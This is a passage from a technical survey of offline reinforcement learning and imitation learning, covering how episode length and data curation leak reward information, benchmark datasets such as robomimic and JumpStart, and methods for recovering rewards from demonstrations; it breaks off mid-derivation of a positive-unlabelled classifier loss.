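*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tiny tasks that expose this problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the other, so it should stop early. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation did the opposite. On a benchmark where long episodes are good, the first two would look much better for reasons unrelated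 to learning the reward.

Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns from comparisons between segments of equal length. In these tasks all such segments have the same return, so the comparisons carry no information and the learned reward keeps its random starting values. Some runs still performed like an expert, by luck, while others did no better than random. (Shin and colleagues credit this paper with the general point about constant rewards, but it demonstrates the effect only on these toy tasks.)

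The learners in those experiments could interact with the environment, but an offline log can leak information about the task in the same way, as the survival instinct on Hopper shows. The way people collect and clean the data leaks more information.

- **Goal states that end the recording.** If the recording of the ball in the maze stopped whenever the ball reached the target, anyone could find the target by listing the places where recordings stop. A terminal flag gives a learning algorithm the same information.
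- **Time limits.** In goal-reaching problems, Li and colleagues note, people normally stop recording if the agent hasn't reached the goal in time. As in their Meta-World data, the way a run ends then separates success from failure. A time limit does no harm of this kind if it applies to every run alike, successful or not.
- **Discarded failures.** If the collector keeps only the trips that reached the target, behaviour cloning will learn to go to the target. Collectors can have the same effect without deleting anything, by letting only qualified operators act or by having someone intervene before a serious mistake. Li and colleagues give robotics and healthcare as examples.

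To stop episode length from leaking information about the reward, the imitation developers recommend testing only on fixed-length episodes. Most variable-length tasks are easy to convert, and a companion project called seals has fixed-length versions of many of the simulated robot tasks. By default, the imitation library blocks training GAIL and similar methods on variable-length episodes. It allows behaviour cloning, which learns from single transitions and can't exploit episode length, although cloning can still benefit when failures are discarded. The developers also mention a correction by Kostrikov and colleagues that removes an algorithm's bias toward rewards of one sign, but the leak remains and every algorithm can then exploit it equally.

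Runs in an offline dataset have to be made the same length during collection. The robot should stay on the floor after a fall, and the arm should keep moving after it has opened the door, until the run reaches the fixed number of steps. Deleting the final steps from an existing log doesn't achieve this. ATAC still learned to stay upright on Hopper even when the recorded falls were removed.

Fixed length isn't sufficient either, since expert data such as halfcheetah-expert need no reward even when every episode has the same length.

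### Small tasks that isolate one problem

Freire and colleagues compare their tasks to unit tests in software. Unit tests are less realistic than a test of the whole program, but they are quicker and better at locating a fault. Each task should test one thing and be as simple as possible, and the suite should cover many abilities.

One of their tasks, which concerns the supervision, is a tree with seven states where the agent chooses left or right twice. The expert starts at the root and always goes right, to a leaf worth +2. The learner starts on the left branch and can only reach leaves worth +1 and −1, which the expert's demonstrations never cover. Methods that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random because they had learned that going right is good, and going right leads the learner to −1. The method that learned from comparisons solved the task easily, since it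 could compare the two leaves directly. On a larger benchmark, a failure like this could easily be mistaken for a weakness of the algorithm when the demonstrations lack the necessary information.

All of these tasks are interactive, but a benchmark builder could easily turn them into offline datasets. With only three or seven states, a short log of random actions covers every transition, so poor coverage can't explain a failure.

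### Shin and colleagues' new tasks

Shin and colleagues made their own tasks from existing environments, with preference labels as the supervision.

The first new task uses the medium-sized maze and adds a region in the middle that the ball should avoid on its way to the goal. After 25 comparisons chosen by the algorithm, the learned policy took a longer route around the region.

The other maze tasks use a maze without inner walls. The log contains trips between random points on a five-by-three grid. From this one log, Shin and colleagues trained policies that make the ball circle the maze in either direction, stay near the top, or trace a "Z" or a "2". One of the authors supplied the labels for the counter-clockwise orbit. In a small pilot study, six other people each supplied labels for the same orbit, with nearly identical results.

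No trip in the log is a complete orbit, so the policy must have joined parts of different trips, some along one side of the maze and some along the next. This goes further than joining A to B and B to C to reach a goal, because an orbit has no final position and so couldn't be described by a reward that only marks a goal. The recovered reward can depend on velocity as well as position, so it can favour moving down on the left side and up on the right. However, the evidence for these shapes is a set of plotted trajectories, with no success rate.

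The CartPole tasks do have numbers. Shin and colleagues changed the environment so that every run lasts 200 steps, which lets the pole swing below the track and the cart leave the visible area. They recorded 1,000 runs of random actions. From that log they trained one policy to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise like a windmill and one to spin it counter-clockwise, in each case with the cart near the middle. The table gives the average number of steps per run that count as the desired behaviour:

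| Behaviour | Random data | Learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | 23.07 | 111.35 |
| Clockwise windmill | 71.39 | 128.20 |
| Counter-clockwise windmill | 72.12 | 190.37 |

In the balancing task, a step counts as successful if the pole is within 24 degrees of upright and the cart is in view. The learned policy met this standard for more than half of each run, nearly five times as often as in the random data. As in the maze, the learner combined fragments of good behaviour into sustained behaviour. This works only if the data contain short stretches of balancing to learn from, and random actions on a harder robot might never produce the equivalent.

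In the windmill tasks, a step counts as clockwise if the cart is in view and the pole is turning clockwise, however slowly. A policy that kept the cart in view while the pole swung back and forth would therefore score about 100 in each direction. By comparison, 190 is an excellent result and 128 is a modest one. The two tasks are mirror images and the data are almost evenly balanced between them, so the difference probably comes from the labels or from chance in training. The standard errors, 0.14 and 1.43 steps, are far too small to explain it, probably because they measure variation between test runs of one trained policy and leave out variation between training runs.

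Shin and colleagues compare these policies only with the random data, not with oracle agents or agents trained on a trivial reward. Still, the windmill results show that the labels mattered. An agent trained on zero rewards would learn a single policy for both windmill tasks. Because the pole can't turn both ways in the same step, that policy could score at most 200 on the two tasks combined. The two learned policies scored a combined 318.57. There is no such check for balancing, where a zero-reward agent might have done better or worse than the random data.

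### Datasets available now

Random actions work for CartPole, but more complex robots need better exploration. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had agents explore without any task reward, then added a particular task's reward to the recorded data. On the resulting dataset, ExORL, ordinary trial-and-error algorithms matched or beat the best specialised offline ones. This makes ExORL useful for testing rewards, because an algorithm that does well without pessimism has no survival instinct to help it.

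In their 2026 paper on learning from preferences, Yang and colleagues chose ExORL to avoid the survival instinct in D4RL. They used 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. A cheetah runs or walks, forwards or backwards. A two-legged walker walks, stands, runs or flips, and a four-legged robot runs, walks, stands or jumps. A point mass moves to one of four corners. Many of these tasks conflict, so no single policy could do well on all of them.

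The abstract of the ExORL paper mentions no trivial-reward test, and Yang and colleagues' main results include no agent trained on a trivial reward. Because the tasks conflict, the reward very likely matters, but we can't tell from this how much it matters for each task. An agent trained on a trivial reward might easily learn to stand, for example.

Exploratory data can also have gaps. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results for the bottom-right corner mainly to the point mass rarely having gone there. Among the methods they list with access to the true reward, the best score in that corner was only 236, compared with at least 795 in each of the others. A low score there is therefore weak evidence that a recovered reward is poor.

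Besides exploration, replay data is another alternative to D4RL. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi et al., 2024), which introduced the preference method LiRE, also cites the problem of wrong rewards in D4RL as the reason for collecting new data. Most of its analysis uses replay data from Meta-World, the robot-arm suite, so the behaviour ranges from clumsy to fairly skilled. Choi and colleagues also made datasets by adding noise to an expert policy.

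On the box-closing task, IQL succeeded 93.4% of the time with the true reward, but only 10.3% with a standard reward model fitted to 500 preference labels. The reward clearly makes a difference there, but the learned reward was poor, and a reward of zero everywhere might do better than a misleading one. On the drawer-opening task, the same standard method reached 98.1%, against 100% with the true reward. That reward may be easy to recover, or the data may not need one. Training with trivial rewards would settle the question, but the paper's main comparisons don't include them. This test is especially important here because the data come from agents that were learning from the true reward, so the data may favour good states.

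Omi and colleagues describe two newer benchmarks that address other limitations of D4RL. Rafailov and colleagues proposed D5RL as its successor because algorithms were close to the maximum score on the original tasks. D5RL has more realistic robots and combines data from scripts, human operators and play. Park and colleagues' OGBench has 85 datasets in eight types of environment, and it tests stitching, long tasks and unpredictable environments. Its policies receive the goal as an input, so a tester would have to hide the goal to use OGBench for reward recovery, since knowing the goal largely amounts to knowing the reward.

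Omi and colleagues mention no trivial-reward test for D5RL or OGBench. The mixture of sources in D5RL and the many goals in OGBench suggest that the reward matters, but scripts and human operators may mostly record successes, so neither benchmark should be assumed to pass such a test.

The trivial-reward results for D4RL are a reasonable warning about the new versions of its data in Minari, a maintained collection, but the tests need repeating on those versions. Omi and colleagues' study provides a partial substitute. They left out some datasets that every method they tried could solve, including behaviour cloning, which uses no rewards, so those datasets can't have needed a reward. They also trained cloning on the datasets they kept and released the scores of all their policies. A builder can therefore look up how close cloning comes to the best method that uses rewards, and reject datasets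 where the gap is small. A large gap isn't enough to accept a dataset, because an agent trained with every reward set to zero can also beat cloning easily, as ATAC did on hopper-medium.

### Are such benchmarks too artificial?

People who collect data for a real purpose usually try to do something useful. Li and colleagues argue that this is why positive data bias is common, and suggest that practitioners could exploit the bias when good rewards are hard to obtain. A benchmark without the bias may therefore make offline RL look more dependent on its reward than it is in practice. Random exploration is also impossible in medicine and in much of robotics.

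This is a good argument for also testing on biased data, but it doesn't make biased data suitable for comparing recovered rewards. If a hospital's records already lead any cautious algorithm to good treatment, a high score shows that the records are good, but not which of two reward-learning methods a researcher should use on other data. Li and colleagues add that the bias may conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

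Varied data are also more realistic than the objection assumes. Shin and colleagues note that people often have records from tasks other than the one they now care about. For example, a warehouse robot's log may cover a hundred errands, all done competently, when the owner wants a new errand done. Such a log is realistic and doesn't single out the new errand, so benchmark builders who can get this kind of data should prefer it to data from random exploration.

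Early termination can be acceptable too if it reveals little of the task. The imitation developers give the example of a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end when it falls over. Staying upright is a small part of the problem, so the reward still matters very much. They ask researchers who use such a task to disclose prominently that termination reveals part of it.

### A specification

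1. Record behaviour from many tasks, or from exploration without a reward, and check that the log covers the states that each test task requires.
2. Give every run the same length, and keep recording after a success or a failure.
3. Keep the failed runs. Document every rule for stopping, intervening in or excluding a run.
4. Define at least two conflicting tasks on the same log.
5. Hide the true reward, and any goal or success flag that reveals it, from everything except the scripted teacher and the final scoring. Choosing an algorithm's settings by true score breaks this rule.
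6. For each task and each offline algorithm, publish the results of the full trivial-reward test, including the negated reward and the cloned policy. Use enough seeds to measure the differences.
7. Use a task to compare recovered rewards only if the oracle agent does it well and beats both the cloned policy and the best trivial reward by much more than the variation between seeds.
8. Add a biased dataset from the same environment, with the same tasks, and report its results separately.

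## Using human demonstrations as training data

Developers of real robots or tutoring programs usually have human demonstrations to train on rather than exploratory data. Human demonstrations are harder to learn from than machine-generated ones, and many algorithms perform poorly on them even when given the true reward.

### Averaging two good actions

Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar. Half of the operators steer left around it and half steer right. Let −1 be full left, +1 full right and 0 straight ahead. A cloning policy that outputs a single number $a$ and trains on squared error minimises

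$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1$$

The loss is lowest at $a = 0$, where it is 1. Either of the routes that people took has a loss of 2. The policy with the lowest training loss therefore drives straight into the pillar. More demonstrations or better operators don't help, because both routes were already good.

One remedy is a policy that outputs a probability distribution with several peaks. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a mixture of Gaussians. When they switched to a policy that outputs a single action, the success rate on a two-armed task demonstrated by several operators fell by 58% in relative terms.

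Even if a policy's action distribution has separate peaks for steering left and right around a pillar, a policy that chooses afresh at every step can switch between them and hit the pillar. It has to remember its choice or commit to one. A recurrent network carries memory from step to step, and Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) predicts a short sequence of actions at once. VQ-BeT represents actions with discrete codes, so it can choose one kind of behaviour instead of blending several.

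### Pauses, uneven skill and missing failures

People also act on things that the recorded state leaves out, such as what they did a moment ago or how the control device feels. Suppose an operator holds the gripper still above a can for 20 steps, judging the distance, and then lowers it. The log contains 21 nearly identical states, 20 with the action "stay" and one with "descend". A policy that uses only the current state will wait forever if it picks the most common action, or descend at about a twentieth of the operator's speed if it averages the actions.

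Novices pause more, overshoot, correct themselves and try again. When Mandlekar and colleagues had operators move a can between bins, the two most skilled took 143 steps on average and the two least skilled took 304. The novices' corrections have some value because they show how to recover from a mistake.

Skilled operators keep to a few efficient paths, so their demonstrations contain little data about what happens elsewhere, and a value function trained on them has to extrapolate.

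Many collections also keep only successes. If the reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 before that, every recording has the same undiscounted return, and only discounting makes the returns differ. At a discount of 0.99, success after 143 steps is worth about 0.24 at the start, and success after 304 steps is worth about 0.05. A learner can infer that finishing faster is better, but it can't learn which actions cause failure, because the data contains no failures.

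### Human and machine data in robomimic

Mandlekar and colleagues released their data and code as robomimic, which became a common benchmark for learning from human demonstrations. It has five simulated tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can between bins (Can), fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square), passing a hammer between two arms (Transport), and assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it (Tool Hang). Three also have real-robot versions.

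The operators steered the simulated arm remotely with a smartphone while watching a video stream. For most tasks, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations. A separate set has 300 demonstrations per task, 50 from each of six operators: two "better", two "okay" and two "worse". For Transport, which needs two arms, the operators worked in pairs. The machine-generated data for Lift and Can come from a soft actor-critic agent saved at regular points in its training.

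The study compared six algorithms. BC is plain cloning and BC-RNN is cloning with a recurrent network. BCQ restricts Q-learning to actions resembling the recorded ones, CQL is the conservative method described earlier, and IRIS combines value learning with a policy that has memory. The table leaves out HBC, a two-level form of cloning. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds, each taken from the best point in training:

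| Task and data | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL | IRIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift, machine | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Can, machine | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 48.0 |
| Can, experienced | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 | 100.0 |
| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 | 92.7 |
| Square, experienced | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 | 78.7 |
| Square, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 | 52.7 |
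| Transport, experienced | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Transport, six operators | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Tool Hang, experienced | 29.3 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that offline RL is excellent on mixed machine data and much worse on human data. Their results clearly support the claim about human data, where BCQ matched plain behavioral cloning only on Lift, the easiest task, and CQL never did. The evidence for the claim about machine data comes mostly from BCQ, because CQL did no better than cloning on Lift and almost never succeeded on Can.

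The machine data for Can contain 585,000 steps, roughly 25 times as many as the experienced operator's 200 demonstrations contain. The machine data also include many failures, because most of the saved agents that produced them never succeeded. The drop in performance from machine to human data could come partly from having less data and fewer failures.

Memory helped most on the long tasks and on data from several people. On Transport with data from experienced operators, BC-RNN succeeded 71.3% of the time, while BC, which has no memory, succeeded 17.3% of the time. On Tool Hang, however, BC did better than BC-RNN.

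### Removing the weakest operators

Because robomimic labels its operators by skill, Mandlekar and colleagues could train on subsets of them. The results for Square, again in per cent, were:

| Operators | Demonstrations | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Better and okay | 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 22.0 |
| Better and worse | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 15.3 |
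| All six | 300 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 |

Dropping the worst two operators raised BC's score from 52.7% to 56.7% but lowered BC-RNN's from 78.0% to 74.0%, and both differences are within the variation between seeds. On Can, BC rose from 86.0% to 90.7% while BC-RNN stayed at 100%. Adding 100 demonstrations from the worse operators to the 100 from the better ones had a larger effect, lowering BC by 12 points and raising BC-RNN by 7, so whether the worse operators' demonstrations are worth keeping depends on the learning algorithm.

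BCQ did best with the smallest and cleanest dataset, and its score fell from 32.0% to 14.0% when the data tripled. These results are the strangest because BCQ uses a reward to distinguish good actions from bad, so it should handle mixed data better than cloning does.

### Ten algorithms on 114 datasets

Robomimic's algorithms are now old. A more recent study, JumpStart (Omi and colleagues, 2026), compares ten algorithms on 114 datasets in Minari's format, using 162,864 trained policies. The datasets are split evenly between Atari games and continuous-control tasks. Most algorithms had about 200 trials with different settings on each dataset, and the main scores average the best quarter of those trials.

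Omi and colleagues divided the 57 continuous-control datasets by what produced the behaviour:

| Source | Datasets | Leading algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 7 | ACT |
| Cloned policies, wholly or partly | 4 | Decision Transformer |
| Planner with an RL policy | 6 | ACT |
| RL policy | 32 | IQL |
| Script | 8 | BCQ |

On the human data, ACT performed best, followed by VQ-BeT and then Decision Transformer. Neither ACT nor VQ-BeT uses a reward. IQL and ReBRAC, another pessimistic value-based method, did much worse, even though they trained on the recorded rewards. A reward inferred from demonstrations or labels would normally be less accurate than the recorded ones.

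Omi and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how far rankings of algorithms carry over from one source to another. Tau is the share of algorithm pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.164 over the ten pairs of sources by one summary of the scores and 0.173 by another. If there are no ties, two rankings with a tau of 0.164 agree on only about 58% of algorithm pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

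Small groups of datasets produce noisy rankings, so some disagreement is inevitable. To account for this, Omi and colleagues formed random groups of the same sizes, which gave a tau of about 0.26. The sources therefore agree less than random groups do, and the disagreement isn't only between human and machine sources.

The source overlaps almost entirely with the type of task, so this doesn't prove that the source is responsible. Judging by their descriptions, all eight scripted datasets are point mazes and all six planner-with-RL datasets are mazes with a four-legged robot. Grouping datasets by source therefore mostly groups them by task too, which random grouping doesn't do. The robot-hand tasks are the exception, since they come in human, cloned and RL versions. On a scale where 1 means doing as well as the data, ACT scored 0.521 and Decision Transformer 0.041 on door opening with human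 data. With cloned data, ACT scored 0.060 and Decision Transformer 1.229. The task was the same, so the source can reverse a ranking.

There are also only seven human datasets, four for the robot-hand tasks and three for kitchen tasks. On one of the hand tasks, moving an object to a target, the best algorithm scored 0.004, so that dataset provides almost no evidence about which algorithm is better. ACT's lead fits what robomimic showed about memory and commitment, but it is based on six useful datasets from two simulated environments.

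### Estimating the quality of a demonstration

Most demonstration datasets lack skill labels like robomimic's. Several methods try to estimate quality from the recordings alone, so that a learner can discard poor demonstrations or give them less weight.

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a score that needs no training at all. They take the path of the robot's hand in three dimensions, apply a Fourier transform to each coordinate, which splits the motion into slow and fast oscillations, and add up the power:

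$$W = \sum_{\Omega}\sum_{d=1}^{3} |X_d(\Omega)|^2$$

Here $X_d(\Omega)$ is the strength of frequency $\Omega$ in coordinate $d$. Shaky, hesitant motion should add high frequencies and raise $W$, so the user discards the demonstrations with the highest scores.

They tested it on robomimic and on Layman2, which has 300 demonstrations per task from 15 non-experts. They removed half of the demonstrations and used the rest to train a diffusion policy, a cloning method that produces actions by gradually removing noise. With object positions as input, success on Layman2 rose from 31% to 86% for the can task and from 44% to 79% for the nut task. Filtering by the true skill labels gave only 71% and 73%. With camera images as input, success rose from 5% to 21% for the can and from 21% to 34% for the nut. On robomimic the gains were small, but the image-based policy for the nut fell from 87% to 85%.

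In a further test, five older adults at a retirement facility each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave. Sojib and colleagues used them to fine-tune π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. Dropping the 40% of demonstrations with the highest scores raised average success from 15% to 38%. All five participants' policies improved, though each figure comes from only 20 attempts.

The score works in these tests, but the formula doesn't measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies is

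$$\sum_{\Omega} |X_d(\Omega)|^2 = T\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_d(t)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $x_d(t)$ is the position at step $t$. The order of the positions makes no difference. A steady path 1, 2, 3, 4 and a back-and-forth path 1, 3, 2, 4 both score 120. Shaking moves power from low frequencies to high ones without changing the total. The total does grow with the length of the recording and with distance from the origin of the coordinates. Unless Sojib and colleagues' code departs from the formula, the score probably works mainly by removing long demonstrations, which tend to come from less skilled people. They compared it with path length and jerk but not with the number of steps, which would be the obvious check.

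They also acknowledge that a smooth failure can score well. An operator who confidently throws the can out of the bin would pass the filter.

### Estimating the skill of a demonstrator

If the log records who gave each demonstration, a learner can compare demonstrators. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everyone draws from the same two behaviours, one optimal and one not, and that people differ only in the fraction $\alpha_i$ of their actions that are optimal.

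The LEOS-IL method trains a classifier to predict which person produced each state-action pair. Suppose Ann has skill $\alpha = 0.8$, Bob has skill $\alpha = 0.2$, and they recorded equal amounts of data. A pair that only the optimal policy would produce came from Ann with probability 0.8, and one that only the worse policy would produce came from Ann with probability 0.2. If the skills are known, the classifier's prediction therefore shows how good the action is. They aren't known, so the method starts with random values. It then trains the classifier, calculates the share of each person's actions that look optimal, uses those shares as the new skills, and repeats.

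If the estimated skills collapse to nearly the same value, the method restarts. Swapping the "good" and "bad" labels explains the data equally well, so an expert has to check a few state-action pairs to determine which label is which, though one pair is usually enough.

Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with six demonstrators. When the demonstrators' true skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the offline stage labelled at least 99.9% of the pairs correctly. When they ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, accuracy was between 86% and 97%, but about 90% of the pairs were suboptimal, so labelling every pair suboptimal would have been about 90% accurate. On the two-legged walker, 57% of the pairs labelled optimal were actually suboptimal. A later stage corrected most of these errors, but it needs to act in the environment, so it can't be used offline. That stage also uses the scores as a reward,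 which places it with methods that infer rewards from demonstrations.

Pan and colleagues simulated each demonstrator by mixing actions from a fully trained agent and a half-trained one, exactly as the method assumes. Real people also have their own habits. If Ann always passes the pillar on the left and Bob always passes it on the right, the classifier will separate them perfectly, and the method may well label one of the two routes suboptimal even though both are good.

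Outside robotics, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) studied student and clinical records. Adding imperfect demonstrations improved the learned policies when the demonstrations were weighted by quality, but made the policies worse when the demonstrations were not ranked. A later version, which weights each decision separately instead of applying one weight to a whole trajectory, did better than the earlier one. Separate weights make sense when a poor demonstration contains many good steps.

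### Offline RL or cloning?

In principle, offline RL should outperform behavioral cloning when demonstrations differ in outcome and the reward shows which are better. Cloning copies bad actions as often as they occur in the data. Offline RL can avoid them, combine the good parts of different demonstrations, and skip pauses that only delay the reward. It also has a clear advantage when the data covers many tasks and the user wants only one.

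These advantages depend on accurate values, and the differences in value can be very small. At a discount of 0.99, waiting one step before lowering the gripper is worth 99% as much as lowering it now, and a network has to learn which is better from a few hundred demonstrations. In long tasks, the early values are themselves close to zero. Experienced operators took 469 steps on average for Transport, so a reward of 1 at the end is worth less than 0.01 at the start.

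If every demonstration is good, the reward provides little extra information, and errors in the value estimates can make the policy depart from behaviour that already works. Behavioural cloning should then do better than offline RL, especially if the cloned policy also uses past observations.

Mandlekar and colleagues built a test that should have favoured offline RL. For each of 100 starting positions in the can task, one operator recorded a success and a failure in which the can ends up outside the bin. The two recordings are similar until the grasp, and the reward identifies the successful one. BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time and CQL 6.0%, while BC-RNN, which treated both kinds of recording as equally good, reached 70.0%. IRIS did best, at 75.3%. BC-RNN is nearly perfect when it trains on 100 good demonstrations from the experienced operator, so using the reward only to remove the failures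 and then cloning the rest would probably have beaten every method in the test, including those that used the reward to learn values.

The kitchen datasets in JumpStart give some support to both sides. Every demonstration in "complete" finishes all four subtasks in order, and Omi and colleagues agree with Fu and colleagues that some of "partial" does too but none of "mixed":

| Kitchen dataset | Cloning | Filtered cloning | IQL | ACT |
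| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| complete | 0.885 | 0.841 | 0.221 | 0.917 |
| mixed | 1.740 | 1.974 | 1.942 | 2.521 |
| partial | 2.581 | 2.262 | 2.436 | 2.949 |

As the theory predicts, IQL beat plain cloning on the mixed data, where it could select the better behavior, but failed on the complete data, where there was nothing to select. However, filtered cloning did as well as IQL on the mixed data, and ACT beat both without using the reward. ACT's lead doesn't show that rewards are useless, because ACT also has a different kind of network and predicts several actions at once. None of these studies tested a value-based method with both of these features.

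The best evidence for offline RL comes from real robots. In *On Generalization and Benchmarking on Physical Robots*, Zhou (2023) compared cloning with three offline RL algorithms, including IQL, on four tabletop tasks with more than 6,500 trajectories. Some of the offline RL algorithms beat cloning on certain tasks even when the data were good. They generally beat cloning when the robot had to handle a new task or a region that the data covered poorly, and they could also benefit from data recorded for other tasks. However, the data seem to come mainly from programmed policies, which don't produce the hesitations and changes of plan found in human demonstrations.

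In Islam's classroom trial, by contrast, one group of students used a tutoring program with a policy learned by imitating a small set of student demonstrations, and another used one trained with CQL on a much larger set of past records. After adjustment for earlier test results, the imitation group scored significantly higher, and its policy overrode the students' own choices less than half as often. The two policies differed in both training data and algorithm, so the trial can't separate their effects.

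These results suggest first trying a reward recovered from human data as a filter or weight for a strong cloning method. To count as a success, it should help a policy beat ACT or BC-RNN trained without any reward. Matching an oracle agent trained with CQL on Square would mean little, since that agent succeeds only about 5% of the time even when trained on an experienced operator's demonstrations.

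## Recovering a reward from demonstrations

Someone who wants a robot to do a new task may have a few good demonstrations of it and a much larger log of other behaviour, such as play, failed attempts and other tasks. Cloning only the demonstrations leaves the log unused, but a policy cloned from all the data would imitate the failures too. A reward inferred from the demonstrations could rank the behaviour in the log, so that offline RL can learn from the good parts. The simplest methods only require the demonstrations to be labelled as such. More demanding methods assume that the distance between two states reflects how similar they are, or that the learner can predict which state an action leads to.

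### Ones and zeros

The simplest recovered reward is 1 for every transition in the demonstrations and 0 for all others. It comes from SQIL, an imitation method for agents that can interact with their environment. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) used it offline on robot arms.

A transition labeled 0 can still have value, because value spreads backwards from the demonstrations. Suppose a demonstrated state has value $V$, and in a play recording the robot happens to move a part from the far corner of the table to that state in 50 steps. With a discount of 0.99, the start of the recording has value $0.99^{50}V$, or about $0.61V$, and a state 20 steps before the demonstrated state has value of about $0.82V$. The policy can therefore learn to bring the part to where the demonstrations begin, and then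 do what the demonstrator did.

Huang and colleagues built on IDQL, a method related to IQL. IDQL trains a diffusion model on all the recorded actions, draws several candidate actions from the model and takes the one with the highest value. It was poor at combining parts of different recordings, because two recordings in a continuous space almost never pass through exactly the same state. The value function was usually accurate slightly beyond the data, but the candidates were so close to the recorded actions that they left out the better ones.

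Their method, RISE, widens the choice of candidates. It adds a penalty that forces the diffusion model to treat nearby states alike, and copies actions between states whose camera images are similar according to a pretrained vision model. The table gives success rates as percentages. ILID, one of the baselines, finds stretches of the other data that lead to demonstrated states and clones those together with the demonstrations.

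| Task and extra data | Cloning, demonstrations | Cloning, everything | ILID | IDQL, 0/1 labels | RISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square nut, play | 18.7 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 19.6 | 50.7 |
| Piece assembly, play | 14.7 | 2.0 | 43.3 | 16.3 | 70.7 |
| Piece assembly with tipping, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 51.3 |
| Threading, play | 17.3 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 22.7 |
| Square nut, failures | 8.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 41.3 | 56.0 |
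| Mug clean-up, failures | 31.3 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
| Lampshade, real robot, play | 17.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 82.5 |
| Cloth folding, real robot, play | 0.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| Table leg, real robot, failures | 25.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

With play data, the labels alone helped little in simulation. IDQL scored about the same as cloning the demonstrations on most tasks and worse on threading. Most of RISE's improvement came from the wider choice of actions, so the weak point was turning values into a policy. The labels still mattered, because if they were all zero, every action would have the same value and IDQL would pick among its candidates arbitrarily. It would then behave much like the policy that cloned all the data, which almost never succeeded on the simulated play tasks. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the true reward, so it's unclear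 how much a true reward would add.

The method needs little more than a record of which trajectories are demonstrations, but some of the other data must pass close to the demonstrations. Huang and colleagues found cases where the two sets didn't overlap even after smoothing. Value then can't propagate from the demonstrations to the other data, so value estimates that stay near zero across most of the log are a warning sign of poor overlap. Smoothing also blurs actions that must be precise, so the user has to know where precision matters.

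Another problem is that good behaviour gets less reward the more often it occurs in the unlabelled data. Suppose the same action in the same state occurs 5 times in the demonstrations and 45 times in the rest of the log. Its average label is 0.1, while an equally good action that occurs only in the demonstrations has an average label of 1.

If success ends the episode, labelling every step 1 can also favour slow demonstrations, as any positive constant reward favours longer runs.

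### Classifiers

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, replaced the fixed labels with a classifier, in a method called ORIL. The classifier $R(s)$ outputs a number between 0 and 1 and trains on the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_E}[-\log R(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_U}[-\log(1-R(s))]$$

where $D_E$ contains the demonstrations and $D_U$ the unlabelled data. ORIL then uses $R(s)$ as the reward for the whole dataset. The policy trains with critic-regularised regression (CRR), which clones a recorded action only if its estimated value is higher than that of the policy's own action.

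If $p_E(s)$ and $p_U(s)$ are the frequencies of a state in the two datasets, the loss is lowest at

$$R(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s)+p_U(s)}$$

A state that is equally common in the demonstrations and the unlabelled data gets a reward of 0.5. This improves on fixed labels because similar states share a reward, so a good state in the unlabelled data can score well. But a large network can reach an even lower training loss by memorising the demonstrations and outputting 1 for each of them and 0 for everything else, which reproduces the fixed labels.

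This was a real risk for Żołna and colleagues, who used one in sixteen successful robot-arm episodes as demonstrations, leaving about fifteen unlabelled successes for every demonstration. To discourage the classifier from memorising, they randomly distorted the camera images during training and trained it on only half of the unlabelled data.

They also used a correction called positive-unlabelled learning. Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the unlabelled data is as good as the demonstrations and the rest is failure, so that $p_U = \eta p_E + (1-\eta)p_F$. Nobody has labelled the failures, but subtraction gives their part of the loss:

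$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{F}[-\log(1-R)] = \mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}[-\log(1-R)]$$

Putting this into a loss for telling success from failure gives

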